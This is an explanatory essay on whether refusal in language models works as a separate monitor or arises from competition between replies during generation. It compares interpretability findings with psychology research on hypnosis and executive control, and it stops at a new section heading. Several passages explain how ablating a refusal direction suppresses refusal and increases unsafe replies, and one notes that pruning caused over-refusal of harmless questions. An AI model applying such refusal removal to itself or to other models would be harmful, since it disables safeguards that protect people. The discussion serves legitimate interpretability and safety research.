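# Is refusal in language models a separate monitor or part of generation?

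## What is refusal in a language model, and what would make it a separate monitor?

Refusal in a language model is a reply that declines a request. For example, if a user asks a chat model for working malware, the model might write that it cannot help, perhaps adding a reason or a safer alternative. Developers train chat models to do this, and for many harmful requests it is the main safeguard inside the model. Since 2024, researchers have known how to measure an internal signal that accompanies refusal and how to turn refusal on or off by changing the model's internal numbers, at least in models where those numbers are open to inspection.

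On the separate-monitor account, that signal comes from a process that judges the request and blocks another process that would otherwise have written the answer. On the competition account, refusal needs no separate process, because refusing and complying are rival replies and the model writes whichever becomes stronger during generation. Both accounts are consistent with the fact that models refuse. They differ on whether a drop in the refusal signal leaves the writing process intact but unmonitored, or changes the writing process itself.

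### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It passes all the text so far, including the user's request, through a stack of layers and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same loop produces both recipes and refusals, and it has no special step for refusing.

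A language model is first trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which gives it no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, including some refusals, and adjust its weights (the numbers that training changes) toward replies that human or automated graders prefer. This makes refusals likely where they are appropriate, but it leaves open how the network produces them. Training could build something like an internal checker, or it could simply make an apology the most probable opening after certain requests, and we can't tell which from the training method alone.

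A classifier that runs outside the chat model is a clear case of a separate monitor. Many chat services use one, such as Meta's Llama Guard, to label the request or the reply as safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the service stops the reply and shows a notice. The classifier has its own weights, so switching it off doesn't change what the chat model writes, and retraining the chat model doesn't change how the classifier labels a given piece of text. The question is whether anything inside the chat model is separate in a similar way.

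### Activations, directions and interventions

As a model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space, and how far an activation lies along it can track a property such as whether the request is harmful.

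Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations on harmful requests average (7, 1) and those on harmless requests average (4, −3). Subtracting the second from the first gives r = (3, 4), an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one, with length |r| = 5. If changing activations along r also changes whether the model refuses, r is a refusal direction. The refusal signal for a new activation h is then

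m = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

The numerator multiplies h and r entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths makes m depend only on the angle between h and r, so m runs from −1 to 1. For h = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and m = 24/25 = 0.96. For the harmless average (4, −3), the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, so m = 0. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses this cosine on real activations.

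A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test what information the activations contain. A probe for the toy case could measure how far each activation extends along r. The harmful average is 5 and the harmless average is 0, so a cut-off at 2.5 separates them and classifies the new request, at 4.8, as harmful. This success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may have found only a read-out, like a fuel gauge that tracks the fuel without feeding the engine.

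To test whether r controls refusal, researchers have to change the model's activations. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along r and keeps everything at right angles to it. For (4, 3), the part removed is (2.88, 3.84), which leaves (1.12, −0.84) and a signal of zero. Steering adds r to an activation. Adding it to the harmless average (4, −3) gives (7, 1), and m rises from 0 to about 0.71. If the model stops refusing after ablation, or starts refusing after steering, then the direction affects refusal and doesn't only track it.

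Much depends on how the two sets of requests are chosen, which the toy example doesn't show. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) contrasts 450 harmful prompts with 450 harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. A harmful-versus-harmless contrast picks up whatever differs between the sets. A well-trained model usually recognises harm and prepares to refuse on the same prompts, so both can end up in r. The measurement position also varies, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads the last token of the prompt in one model and the fifth from the end in another. A signal of 0.4 may therefore measure quite different things in different experiments.

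### The single-direction result

The modern work on this starts with Arditi and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights). In each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate direction for each layer and token position they examined. As *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, they then chose among the candidates by intervention. A good statistical fit was not enough, because ablating the direction also had to bypass refusal.

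Across 13 models from several developers, ablating the chosen direction lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful requests and increased unsafe replies, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Changing one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions was therefore enough to suppress or induce refusal. Later work disputes whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence for families of directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering and ablation without claiming that they establish causal mediation.

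Arditi and colleagues scored each reply in two ways. They checked whether it contained a stock refusal phrase, and they used a safety classifier to judge its content. They used both scores because a reply that doesn't refuse can still be no help. It may be vague, wrong or degenerate (incoherent, repetitive or empty).

A model that has stopped refusing may still fail to give a usable harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the weights that contribute most to harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These weights made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters. When they also removed the model's ability to refuse, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. A researcher who counted only refusals would record a complete failure of safety,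 even though the replies often contained nothing usable. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored each reply from 0 to 1 on both its willingness and its specific, relevant content, so that a non-refusal with no substance scores low.

Degenerate text can also spoil a test of the signal itself. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tests whether a general refusal direction predicts how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. It excludes non-responsive outputs, which would otherwise count as engagement, before comparing refusals with engaged replies. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* identifies another limitation of refusal rates. When a model stops refusing, the rate doesn't show whether its harm representation (the information in the activations that marks a request as harmful) is damaged or whether the model no longer acts on an intact one.

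Even if the scoring were perfect and intervening on r worked every time, the results would not show whether the model has a separate monitor. The direction r could carry a monitor's verdict to later layers or, in a model with no monitor, the plan to open with an apology. In both cases, ablating r would make the model answer and steering with r would make it refuse. The direction could even do both jobs, if judging the request and starting the apology are the same computation. The 2024 result narrows down where to look, but it does not show whether judging can change while writing stays the same.

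### Three meanings of "separable"

Researchers call refusal "separable" from other things in at least three senses, and evidence for one often gets cited for another.

The weakest sense is separate representation, which means that a probe can read each of two properties without confusing it with the other. In the toy space, harmfulness could lie along (3, 4) and the language of the request along (4, −3). These directions are at right angles, so neither reading affects the other, even though both come from the same two numbers. *Minionese* summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. However, a single process can keep many such properties apart, so separate representation does not require a second process.

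Separate modifiability is a stricter criterion. Two processes meet it if something can change the first without changing the second, and something else can change the second without changing the first. The external classifier easily meets it.

The third sense is separate location, in which each process has its own part of the machine, such as its own layers or weights. Separate location does not follow from the second sense. Sternberg, in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, distinguishes a flow chart, which describes processes that happen over time, from a circuit diagram, which describes processors, the parts of a machine. Kersten (2016) points out in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models* that three processes might run on three processors, on one, or on some mixture. For example, a shop clerk might check orders in the morning and pack them in the afternoon.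 The owner can change the checking rules without affecting the packing, even though the same clerk does both.

The second sense is the relevant one for the dispute about refusal. Separate representation is too weak a test, since the competition account also allows for separate representations of harm and refusal. Separate location is too strict, since a monitor spread across the same weights as the text generator would still be a monitor if its judgements could change independently. The ability to change independently is a modest standard in cognitive science. Sternberg's *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011) calls it far weaker than the standard of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that mental modules are typically innate, fast and closed off from other information.

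### How to test for separate processes

The psychologist Sternberg (2001) turned the idea into a test in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*. The test uses a measure of each of two supposed processes, A and B, and two experimental manipulations, F and G. To show that the processes are separate, F must change the measure of A but not that of B, and G must change the measure of B but not that of A. Experimenters often test only F, which is not enough because the measure of B may not respond to any manipulation. Finding a G that changes the measure of B rules this out.

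One of Sternberg's examples involves deciding whether to act. Osman and colleagues (1992) showed people a letter or digit. Its position indicated which hand to use, and its category indicated whether to respond at all. They used electrical activity over the motor cortex to estimate how long each decision took. An awkward pairing of positions with hands lengthened the choice of hand by 121 milliseconds and the decision whether to respond by about 3. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart lengthened the decision whether to respond by 43 milliseconds and the choice of hand by 2.5. The two decisions therefore seem to be separate processes in this task, and further data indicated that they ran in parallel.

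Half the argument depends on some effects being small. But a difference may fail a significance test only because the sample is small, and this experiment had six participants. Sternberg calculates that the 2.5-millisecond effect could, at 95% confidence, be as large as 15 milliseconds. Likewise, researchers who report that removing refusal left a model's other abilities "intact" need to say how large a loss they could have detected.

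The test is hard to apply to a language model. Let A be judging the request and B be writing the reply. A probe for harmfulness might measure A. But a working monitor is supposed to affect the reply, so almost anything that changes A will also change the output, and a naive test would reject even a real monitor. Sternberg's solution is that when B works on material from A, the measure of B has to capture how B operates, not what it received. A count of refusals doesn't do this, because it mostly reflects the verdict. A better measure would be how accurate and coherent the model's writing is once it starts to answer. The separate-monitor account would be well supported if one manipulation shifted the verdict without affecting this competence, and another damaged the competence without affecting the verdict.

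Sternberg also wants manipulations that alter a process by degrees without deleting or replacing it. Most refusal experiments use ablation, which is a form of deletion, so they are closer to studies of brain damage. The usual standard of evidence in those studies is the double dissociation, in which one manipulation impairs A but not B, and another impairs B but not A.

A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate modules because one task may be harder than the other. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a damaged knee, which can impair running but not walking, although both need the knee. Finding the opposite pattern as well seems to rule out this explanation. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with acquired reading disorders. One could read 55% of abstract words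 and 36% of concrete ones, while the other could read 13% and 67%. A natural conclusion would be that the brain has one module for each kind of word.

Plaut (1995) showed that the conclusion does not follow. He used a small neural network that had learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings and then to their sounds. The network had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words. Even so, cutting connections near the spelling input mainly damaged abstract words, and cutting connections to a set of "clean-up" units, which turn a rough meaning into an exact one, mainly damaged concrete words. Every word used the whole system. The cuts had different effects because concrete words had more features of meaning in this network and so relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct route from spelling.

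Other network designs show the same effect. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single network to form English past tenses. With 80% of its connections missing from the start, it learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. With a simulated hearing problem that often hid the regular ending, it learned 38% of regulars and 97% of exceptions. Malharin and colleagues used a simpler reading network than Plaut's and found that random damage to one set of connections could produce either of the patterns seen in Plaut's network, depending on which connections were lost. Damage to the other set produced only the deficit for concrete words, so some division of labour had emerged even in this simpler network.

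Bullinaria is less impressed, because the two places that Plaut damaged do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and Bullinaria considers whether to call them modules mostly a matter of terminology. Bullinaria also argues that many apparent double dissociations come from networks so small that single units act as modules, and that they vanish in larger ones. That is a fair objection to tiny simulations, but a double dissociation is still not, as a general principle, a reliable guide to cognitive structure, as the cognitive scientist Chater also concludes. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a reply to Sternberg, raises a related objection to Sternberg's own test. It observes that experimenters usually need to infer modules from a data pattern, which is different from deriving the pattern from the assumption of modules.

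Two results on language models roughly fit this pattern. Arditi and colleagues removed a direction, and the models stopped refusing but could still give harmful help. Orgad and colleagues removed a small set of weights, and the models largely stopped giving harmful help but could still recognise harmful requests and refuse them. On the old reading, the models would have one module for refusing and another for harmful answers. But Plaut's network shows how a single system could give the same results, if the two kinds of reply rely on different parts of it. Orgad and colleagues' pruning also made the models refuse some harmless questions about personal finance, so it did not affect harmful answers alone. Some of the weights that support harmful answers therefore normally hold refusal back, as one would expect if the two kinds of reply compete.

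## How do theories of hypnosis divide monitoring from action?

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether hypnosis separates monitoring from action. The problem resembles the one about refusal because a hypnotised person may do something they would normally hold back from, and an observer has to decide whether a check has failed or something else has changed. Depending on the theory, hypnosis splits executive processes in two, weakens them, disconnects monitoring from control, changes only what the person notices about their own intentions, or disables nothing.

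### Suggestions and the feeling of involuntariness

A hypnotic suggestion describes something that is supposed to happen to the person, such as their arm getting heavy and falling. The hypnotist usually gives it after an induction, a short set of instructions to relax or concentrate. If the suggestion works, the arm falls and the person feels that it fell by itself. This feeling of involuntariness distinguishes the response from ordinary obedience, and *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (Lush and Dienes, 2019) treats it as the central feature of all hypnotic responses.

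People differ widely in how well they respond to hypnotic suggestions, and the differences are fairly stable over time. Dienes and Perner write in *Executive control without conscious awareness* that about 80% of people respond to simple movement suggestions, such as a hand growing heavy, but only about 10% hear a voice that the hypnotist has suggested. Researchers therefore screen volunteers on standard scales and compare "highs", who respond to most suggestions, with "lows", who respond to few. The induction may matter less than it seems to, because how someone responds without an induction best predicts how they respond after one.

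Theories of hypnosis disagree about whether people are right when they feel their arm lowering by itself. In one view, which Lush and Dienes call "dissociated control", the person really lacks control of the arm, and the theory has to explain how they lost it. In the other, "dissociated experience", the person lowers the arm on purpose but doesn't experience being in control, and the theory has to explain why they don't notice the intention.

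### Hilgard's divided executive

Ernest Hilgard's neodissociation theory (1977) is a theory of dissociated experience. In Hilgard's model, habits and skills compete to control behaviour, and an "executive ego" can overrule the winner. The executive both plans actions and monitors them and their surroundings. In hypnosis, an "amnesic barrier" divides the executive into two parts. One part takes in the suggestion and carries it out. The other part talks to the hypnotist but has no access to what the first part does, so it experiences the result as something that just happened. The person keeps the ability to plan, control and perform actions, and loses only the connection between the part that acts and the part that reports.

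Hilgard's main evidence was the "hidden observer". After a suggestion of numbness, a highly hypnotisable person might report little pain from a hand in ice water. Hilgard then told the person that a hidden part of them still knew what was happening, and asked that part to report. Some people then described much more pain, as though part of the mind had felt it all along.

This evidence has two problems. First, hidden observers are rare. Dienes and Perner say that about half of highly suggestible people show one in many studies, or roughly 5% of the population. Most people respond to at least some suggestions, so a divided executive can't be the general explanation of hypnotic responding. Second, Dienes and Perner note that the rate of hidden-observer reports can vary dramatically with the experimenter's overt demands for them. Nicholas Spanos argued that people produce these reports by turning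 their attention towards the pain or away from it, whichever the situation seems to call for. If a separate part of the mind had really felt the pain, its report shouldn't depend so heavily on what the experimenter seemed to want. The reports are therefore poor evidence that awareness is divided, though they don't rule it out, because a hidden part could perhaps be suggestible too.

### Dissociated control and its later version

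In 1994 Erik Woody and Kenneth Bowers proposed a different division, between habitual actions and the system that supervises them. They built on a theory that habits mostly run automatically, while a supervisory attentional system intervenes when a task is new or a habit must be overridden. In their dissociated-control theory, hypnosis weakens this system, which depends on the frontal lobes. A suggestion can then trigger an action directly, much as reaching the usual turning on the way home can make a driver steer into it. Habits remain intact, and the feeling of involuntariness is accurate because the supervisory system did not direct the action.

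Dissociated control explains a falling arm well, but not suggestions that go against habit. When a hypnotist suggests that the number four no longer exists, some people count their fingers as "1, 2, 3, 5, 6". Habit alone would produce the four, so something must be suppressing it. In other examples from Dienes and Perner, highly suggestible people who had learned words from three categories could forget one word from each category on request. Others, told to forget certain words, produced them less often than normal in a word-association task, although habit should have produced them. If hypnosis weakened the supervisor, highly suggestible people should find these suggestions especially hard.

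The later version of the theory separates two jobs that Woody and Bowers had given to one supervisor. Monitoring detects problems, such as two competing responses, and control adjusts attention to deal with them. Jamieson and Woody (2007), in *Dissociated control as a paradigm for cognitive neuroscience research and theorizing*, trace the idea to Hilgard's work on age regression, in which a hypnotised adult feels like a child again. Hilgard speculated that the monitor may fail to offer a correction, so the person confuses imagination with reality. In the version that later researchers tested, monitoring and control can both still work, but control no longer reliably receives what monitoring detects. A hypnotised person could still suppress the number four, because control can still influence action, but would have more trouble noticing a slip and then concentrating harder.

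### Cold control

In Dienes and Perner's cold control theory, hypnosis leaves the supervisor, the intention and the control intact and changes only awareness. The theory builds on the philosopher David Rosenthal's view that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a further thought about being in it. When someone lowers an arm on purpose, the intention is the instruction "lower the arm". Normally the person also has the thought "I am intending to lower my arm", which makes the intention conscious. In a hypnotic response, the intention forms and produces the movement as usual, but the accurate thought about it is missing. The arm goes down under full executive control but feels as if it moved by itself.

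The theory also offers a reason why some suggestions are harder than others. A person who consciously intends not to say "four" is already thinking of four, so they have not forgotten the number. To pass this suggestion, they have to avoid even the thought "I am intending not to say four". An arm suggestion is easier because a person can think consciously about lowering the arm and still feel the movement as involuntary, as long as they have no accurate thought about being aware of the intention. Dienes and Perner propose that highly suggestible people can avoid both kinds of thought, while others can at best avoid the second kind.

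They find support in an experiment by Zamansky and Clark, who asked people to imagine the opposite of what the hypnotist was suggesting, such as bending an arm while hearing that it was rigid. Highs responded as well as ever, but lows responded much worse than before. Highs apparently don't need to think consciously about the suggested action to carry it out. This counts against older theories in which people respond by becoming absorbed in images that match the suggestion, but it doesn't show that highs have an unconscious intention.

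An unconscious intention is hard to tell apart from no intention. Bowers and Woody asked people to avoid thinking about their favourite car for two minutes. This is usually difficult, because trying not to think of something tends to bring it to mind. After a hypnotic induction, highly hypnotisable people managed it better than people low in hypnotisability. Bowers and Woody concluded that the highly hypnotisable people had no intention to suppress the thought, so nothing kept reminding them of it. Dienes and Perner reply that they could have had the intention without being aware of it, which also fits the result.

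### Theories without a divided mind

Sociocognitive theorists explain hypnosis in the same terms as other social behaviour. In Spanos's account, people respond to suggestions to achieve their goals, guided by their understanding of what a hypnotised person does. They also expect to feel that things are happening to them, so they interpret their own actions that way. Irving Kirsch and Steven Lynn's response-set theory adds that an intention or expectation puts a person in a state of readiness, called a response set, and a cue then triggers the response automatically. For example, a driver who is ready to brake doesn't make a new decision when the light turns red. Since ordinary actions are automatic in this sense, a hypnotic response can also be automatic without a weakened supervisor or an amnesic barrier.

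A common objection is that expectation is too weak to produce the more dramatic effects of hypnosis. Dienes and Perner cite an experiment by Wagstaff and colleagues, who showed people a series of blank sheets and then one with a figure 8 on it. Even participants who were completely confident that they would see nothing saw the 8. Yet highly hypnotizable people can fail to see words in plain view after a suggestion. In cold control theory, expectation only has to affect whether people notice that they are using imagination or attention to change what they see.

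Dienes and Perner acknowledge that Spanos had already made claims that amount to cold control, and that their own theory can be put in everyday terms as acting on intentions without being aware of them. Cold control theory therefore overlaps a good deal with the sociocognitive approach. It also adopts Rosenthal's account of consciousness. Sociocognitive theorists hold that hypnosis is not a special state, a question that cold control theory leaves open.

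### Does hypnosis disconnect monitoring from control?

Many tests of these theories use the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in coloured ink and name the colour of the ink. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink don't match, such as when "red" is printed in blue, because they have to hold back the habit of reading. A weakened supervisor should make that habit harder to hold back.

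Jamieson and Sheehan (2004), in *An empirical test of Woody and Bowers's dissociated-control theory of hypnosis*, found the predicted impairment in highly hypnotizable people, who made more Stroop errors in total during hypnosis than outside it. People low in hypnotizability did not. The highly hypnotizable group also made less use of rehearsal, in which a person keeps repeating the task to themselves. Jamieson and Sheehan proposed that hypnosis disconnects the anterior cingulate cortex from the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The anterior cingulate becomes more active when responses compete, and many researchers think that lateral frontal areas, such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, then direct more attention to the task.

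Egner, Jamieson and Gruzelier (2005), in *Hypnosis decouples cognitive control from conflict monitoring processes of the frontal lobe*, used brain scans to look for a disconnection between monitoring and control. They tested 11 highly hypnotizable people and 11 people with low hypnotizability, both in a normal state and after a recorded induction that contained no suggestions about the task. Conflict-related activity in the cingulate rose under hypnosis in the highly hypnotizable group and fell slightly, but not significantly, in the other group. The change differed significantly between groups (F(1,20) = 6.27, p < 0.05). Activity in a lateral control area did not differ between groups or conditions. Egner and colleagues reasoned that more conflict should normally bring more control, and since it didn't, monitoring seemed to have kept working while its link to control failed.

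The conclusion relies heavily on the lateral area, where the evidence is weak. No lateral area passed the study's main statistical threshold for being more active when people named ink colours than when they read words. One passed only a looser threshold, with no correction for the number of places tested. It was also lower and further back than the areas that earlier studies had linked to adjustments from one trial to the next, and Egner and colleagues think it probably reflects sustained attention to the task. The missing increase in control might therefore have occurred elsewhere or been too small to detect in 22 people. Sternberg's test for separate processes also requires a manipulation that changes control but not monitoring. This experiment had none, because naming colours went with more activity in both areas.

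Two to four weeks later, Egner and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of the same people. On the trials with most conflict, fast rhythms at the middle and left of the forehead became less coordinated under hypnosis in highs and more coordinated in lows, as expected if the link were broken. They report the effect as significant at the 0.05 level, although the printed figures (F = 2.51 with 4 and 15 degrees of freedom) give a p-value of about 0.09. Hypnosis did not make highs slower or less accurate in either session. Egner and colleagues attribute this to the long pauses between trials, but the brain measures still differed without the impairment they were meant to explain.

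Electrical signals in the brain just after a mistake provide better support for the later theory. An early signal is followed by a second one, which some researchers link to updating one's approach. Egner and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which hypnosis left the early signal unchanged in more hypnotisable people but abolished the later one. *Hypnosis and the Dissociation*, a 2012 conference poster by Cleary, Jamieson and colleagues, reported that the early signal was larger in highly hypnotisable people under hypnosis and that the later one was again impaired. Both results suggest that people under hypnosis still detect their errors but make less use of them.

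Other findings are less favourable. Faerman and Spiegel (2021), in *Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience*, cite work that found less activity in the upper part of the cingulate in highly hypnotisable people during hypnosis, whereas Egner and colleagues found more. They also describe a study of 180 people in which hypnotisability did not correlate with any of three measures of inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual response. *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* (2024) concludes that hypnosis without task-related suggestions has no reliable effect on cognitive tasks. De Pascalis (2024), in *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability*, a review that drew on 270 studies, finds some support for disrupted communication among control areas, but reports that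 the imaging results are inconsistent and that researchers do not agree on which regions are responsible. This is partly because laboratories use different inductions, suggestions and tasks.

Expectation could also explain why people make more Stroop errors in hypnosis. In *Placebo-Suggestion Modulates Conflict Resolution in the Stroop Task* (2013), participants wore an electrode cap that experimenters described as a "brain wave" machine. Some believed it would improve their colour perception, and others believed it would make it worse. Interference in accuracy fell in the first group and rose in the second, with no hypnosis involved. Highs who expect hypnosis to make them drowsy and unfocused might perform worse for the same reason. Jamieson and Sheehan's result fits dissociated control, but sociocognitive theories can explain it too.

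### Suggestions that improve control

Hypnosis can also make the Stroop task easier. In *Hypnotic Suggestion and the Modulation of Stroop Interference*, Raz, Shapiro and colleagues (2002) tested 16 highly suggestible and 16 less suggestible people with and without a posthypnotic suggestion (one that takes effect after hypnosis ends) to see the words as gibberish. Palfi, Parris and colleagues (2022) report in *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* that this "word blindness" suggestion roughly halves interference in highly suggestible people, and that independent laboratories have replicated the effect.

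Raz, Fan and Posner (2005) repeated the test with brain scans and scalp electrodes in 16 adults, according to Science News' *Hypnosis subdues the visual brain*. With the suggestion, highs were faster and more accurate than less hypnotisable people. They also had less activity in visual areas and in the anterior cingulate, according to Scientific American's *Scans Show How Hypnosis Affects Brain Activity*. Egner and colleagues found the opposite change in the cingulate, but the results don't conflict because they tested hypnosis without any help for the task, while Raz and colleagues tested a suggestion designed to remove the conflict. If highs stop reading the words, there is less conflict for the cingulate to detect.

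Dienes and Perner cite the effect as evidence against dissociated control, since people with a weakened supervisor should not get better at suppressing a habit as strong as reading. Raz's participants were no longer hypnotised when they did the task, so a defender could reply that their supervisors had recovered. But Egner and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which attentional instructions also reduced interference during hypnosis. They conclude that the disconnection must be "highly malleable", which keeps the theory compatible with these results but makes it harder to test.

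Raz told reporters that the 2005 result was not mere social compliance, because the change was "actually happening at the brain level", according to BioEd Online. The scans make it unlikely that people were only pretending to see gibberish, but they don't show that the effect was involuntary, since deliberately looking away from a word would also change brain activity. Raz also speculated that hypnosis might not be necessary, and Parris and Dienes (2013) later found that highly suggestible people respond more strongly to the word-blindness suggestion than people low in suggestibility, even without hypnosis.

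If cold control theory is right, highly hypnotisable people are using some ordinary strategy without noticing, and people should be able to use the same strategy on purpose. Palfi and colleagues tested four candidates on 57 students, most of them of medium hypnotisability, without mentioning hypnosis. In separate blocks of 144 trials, the students looked away from the word, blurred their vision, focused on a single letter, or kept the goal of naming the colour in mind. In a fifth block they used none of these. Looking away and blurring both reduced interference substantially, and did so again in a second experiment.

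However, neither strategy reproduced the hypnotic effect. Interference is the extra time people take when the word names the wrong colour, compared with a neutral word such as "ship". The word-blindness suggestion reduces interference by making people faster on the conflicting words. Looking away and blurring did not speed up those responses, so the gap must have narrowed because people became slower on the neutral words. The result does not refute cold control theory, since highs may use a strategy that nobody has tested. But the theory requires such a strategy, and researchers have not found one for this suggestion.

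People may use more than one strategy to reduce Stroop errors under hypnosis. *Now You See One Letter, Now You See Meaningless Symbols* (Perri, Bianco and colleagues, 2021) compared a suggestion to see only the central letter of each word with a suggestion to see meaningless symbols. Both reduced Stroop errors, but through different brain mechanisms. One person may be changing what they look at while another changes how they process what they see, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

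Suggested movements show the gap between action and experience more directly. In *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements* (2013), Deeley, Walsh and colleagues scanned 15 highly hypnotisable people as they moved a joystick under hypnosis, and could analyse the data from 11. In one condition the participants moved it normally. In another, the hypnotist suggested that the hand would move by itself. The amount of movement did not differ significantly, but people felt less control after the suggestion. The supplementary motor area, which is active in planning movements, was also less closely coupled with areas that carry them out. Cold control theory predicts the intact movement and the changed feeling, but the weaker coupling could equally mean that planning really had less influence on the hand. The researchers had excluded seven candidates who did not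 reliably feel the change, so the results apply only to people in whom the suggestion works.

The evidence counts most clearly against the original dissociated-control theory, because hypnotised people can do things that need executive control. Neodissociation theory is also weak as a general account, because it depends so much on the hidden observer. The later theory, in which monitoring continues but control fails to respond, has some direct support from error signals and brain scans, though the samples are small and other results conflict with it. Cold control and the sociocognitive theories best explain how flexible and goal-directed hypnotic behaviour is. Current evidence barely distinguishes them from each other, and neither fully explains word blindness.

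### Orne and Evans: compliance without a disabled monitor

The monitoring in the Stroop experiments detects competition between responses. Refusal is closer to a different kind of check, judging whether an act is too dangerous to carry out. For decades, some psychologists believed that hypnosis could disable this check.

Their evidence came from two studies. In 1939 Rowland asked hypnotised people to pick up a rattlesnake and to throw concentrated acid at an assistant. Most of them tried, with invisible glass protecting them from the snake. Of 42 unhypnotised people asked to pick up the snake, all but one were too frightened to go near its box. In 1952 Young obtained similar results with seven of eight hypnotised people, who recoiled from the same acts when awake. These results seemed to show that hypnosis had removed a safeguard.

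Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, suspected that the comparison was unfair because Rowland and Young had pressed their hypnotised participants to comply but had not put the same pressure on people who were awake. Orne and Evans therefore repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney and added a group of six simulators, who had shown no response to hypnosis in at least two sessions. Evans asked the simulators to try to fool Orne, the hypnotist, by pretending to be deeply hypnotised. They received no special training and did not know what they would have to do. Orne did not know who was pretending, so he could not treat the two groups differently.

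Each session began with harmless tasks. The participant took a coin, a piece of chalk, a lizard and a harmless snake out of a box. Then an assistant in thick gloves put in a red-bellied black snake, one of the most venomous in Australia, and the hypnotist asked the participant to pick it up. A sheet of glass, lowered silently into place, stopped the participant's hand. Next, the participant watched a coin dissolving in fuming nitric acid, and the hypnotist asked the participant to take it out with a bare hand, then immediately washed the hand in soapy water. During the washing, the hypnotist secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. Finally, the hypnotist told the participant to throw "the acid" in the assistant's face.

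Orne and Evans also tested people who were awake and not pretending, and varied whether the experimenter's manner implied that they would comply.

| Participants | What the experimenter conveyed | Response to the three dangerous-looking requests |
|---|---|---|
| Six hypnotised | Compliance expected | Five carried out all three; the sixth became upset at the harmless lizard and did not go on |
| Five of the same people, awake the next day | Compliance not necessarily expected | Two tried to pick up the snake and throw the acid; another took out the coin |
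| Six pretending to be hypnotised | Compliance expected | All six attempted all three |
| Six awake, told they were a control group | Compliance expected | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of those five refused the snake |
| Six awake, treated like Rowland's comparison group | Refusal expected | Three tried to pick up the snake; one attempted both acid tasks |
| Six awake, with no harmless tasks first | Mixed, because the experimenters misunderstood each other | Two tried to pick up the snake and throw the acid; a third tried to take out the coin |

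The hypnotised group's behaviour matched the earlier findings, but the simulators were at least as willing. People who were awake and knew they were controls were almost as compliant when the experimenter took compliance for granted. Orne and Evans also informally showed the tasks to university colleagues who were not subjects. The colleagues all refused even to take the coin out of the acid, and persuasion did not change their minds. Compliance depended heavily on how the experimenter asked and on whether the person was a subject in an experiment.

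Interviews afterwards helped to explain why. Participants had found the tasks repugnant, and many had felt uneasy, but nearly all who complied were convinced that they would not be harmed. They correctly assumed that the experimenters, as responsible scientists, had taken precautions, but they were wrong about most of the details. Some thought that the snake had no venom or no fangs, and others that the liquid wasn't acid or that the assistant would duck. One believed that the assistant was an illusion produced by mirrors.

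A person can therefore do something that looks dangerous while their judgement of danger is working normally. The simulators had a working check but still performed the acts because they judged the whole situation to be safe. To show that hypnosis had disabled the check, Rowland and Young would have needed evidence that unhypnotised people refuse under the same instructions and pressure. Otherwise, the experimenter's expectations could explain the compliance. They would also have needed evidence that the hypnotised people believed the acts were actually harmful, because a working check would not stop acts they thought were safe.

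Orne and Evans say their study can't settle whether hypnosis can make people do harm, and it did not show that hypnosis leaves judgement intact. Almost everyone in the hypnotised and simulating groups complied, so the groups had little room to differ. The same behaviour may also have had different causes. Hypnotised participants later said they had felt passive and had not worried much about the consequences or the safeguards, while the simulators seemed more hesitant about the snake and threw the acid more violently. These observations are only suggestive, because the assistant who made them knew which group each person belonged to. A decisive experiment would need an act that simulators refuse, and Orne and Evans doubted a laboratory could provide one. They had not yet found a request that was safe to make but that people would refuse even when the experimenter expected them to comply.

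## How do theories of executive control explain stopping an unwanted response?

Orne and Evans could see who reached for the snake, but not how those who refused had held the movement back. Psychologists who study executive control, the ability to override habits and impulses, have more detailed theories of stopping because they can time it in milliseconds and simulate it on a computer. In most of these theories, wanted and unwanted actions compete, but the theories differ on how a person detects that the wrong action is winning. People catch many of their own speech mistakes before saying them, and researchers disagree about whether speakers have a separate monitor that detects these mistakes.

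### Contention scheduling and the supervisor

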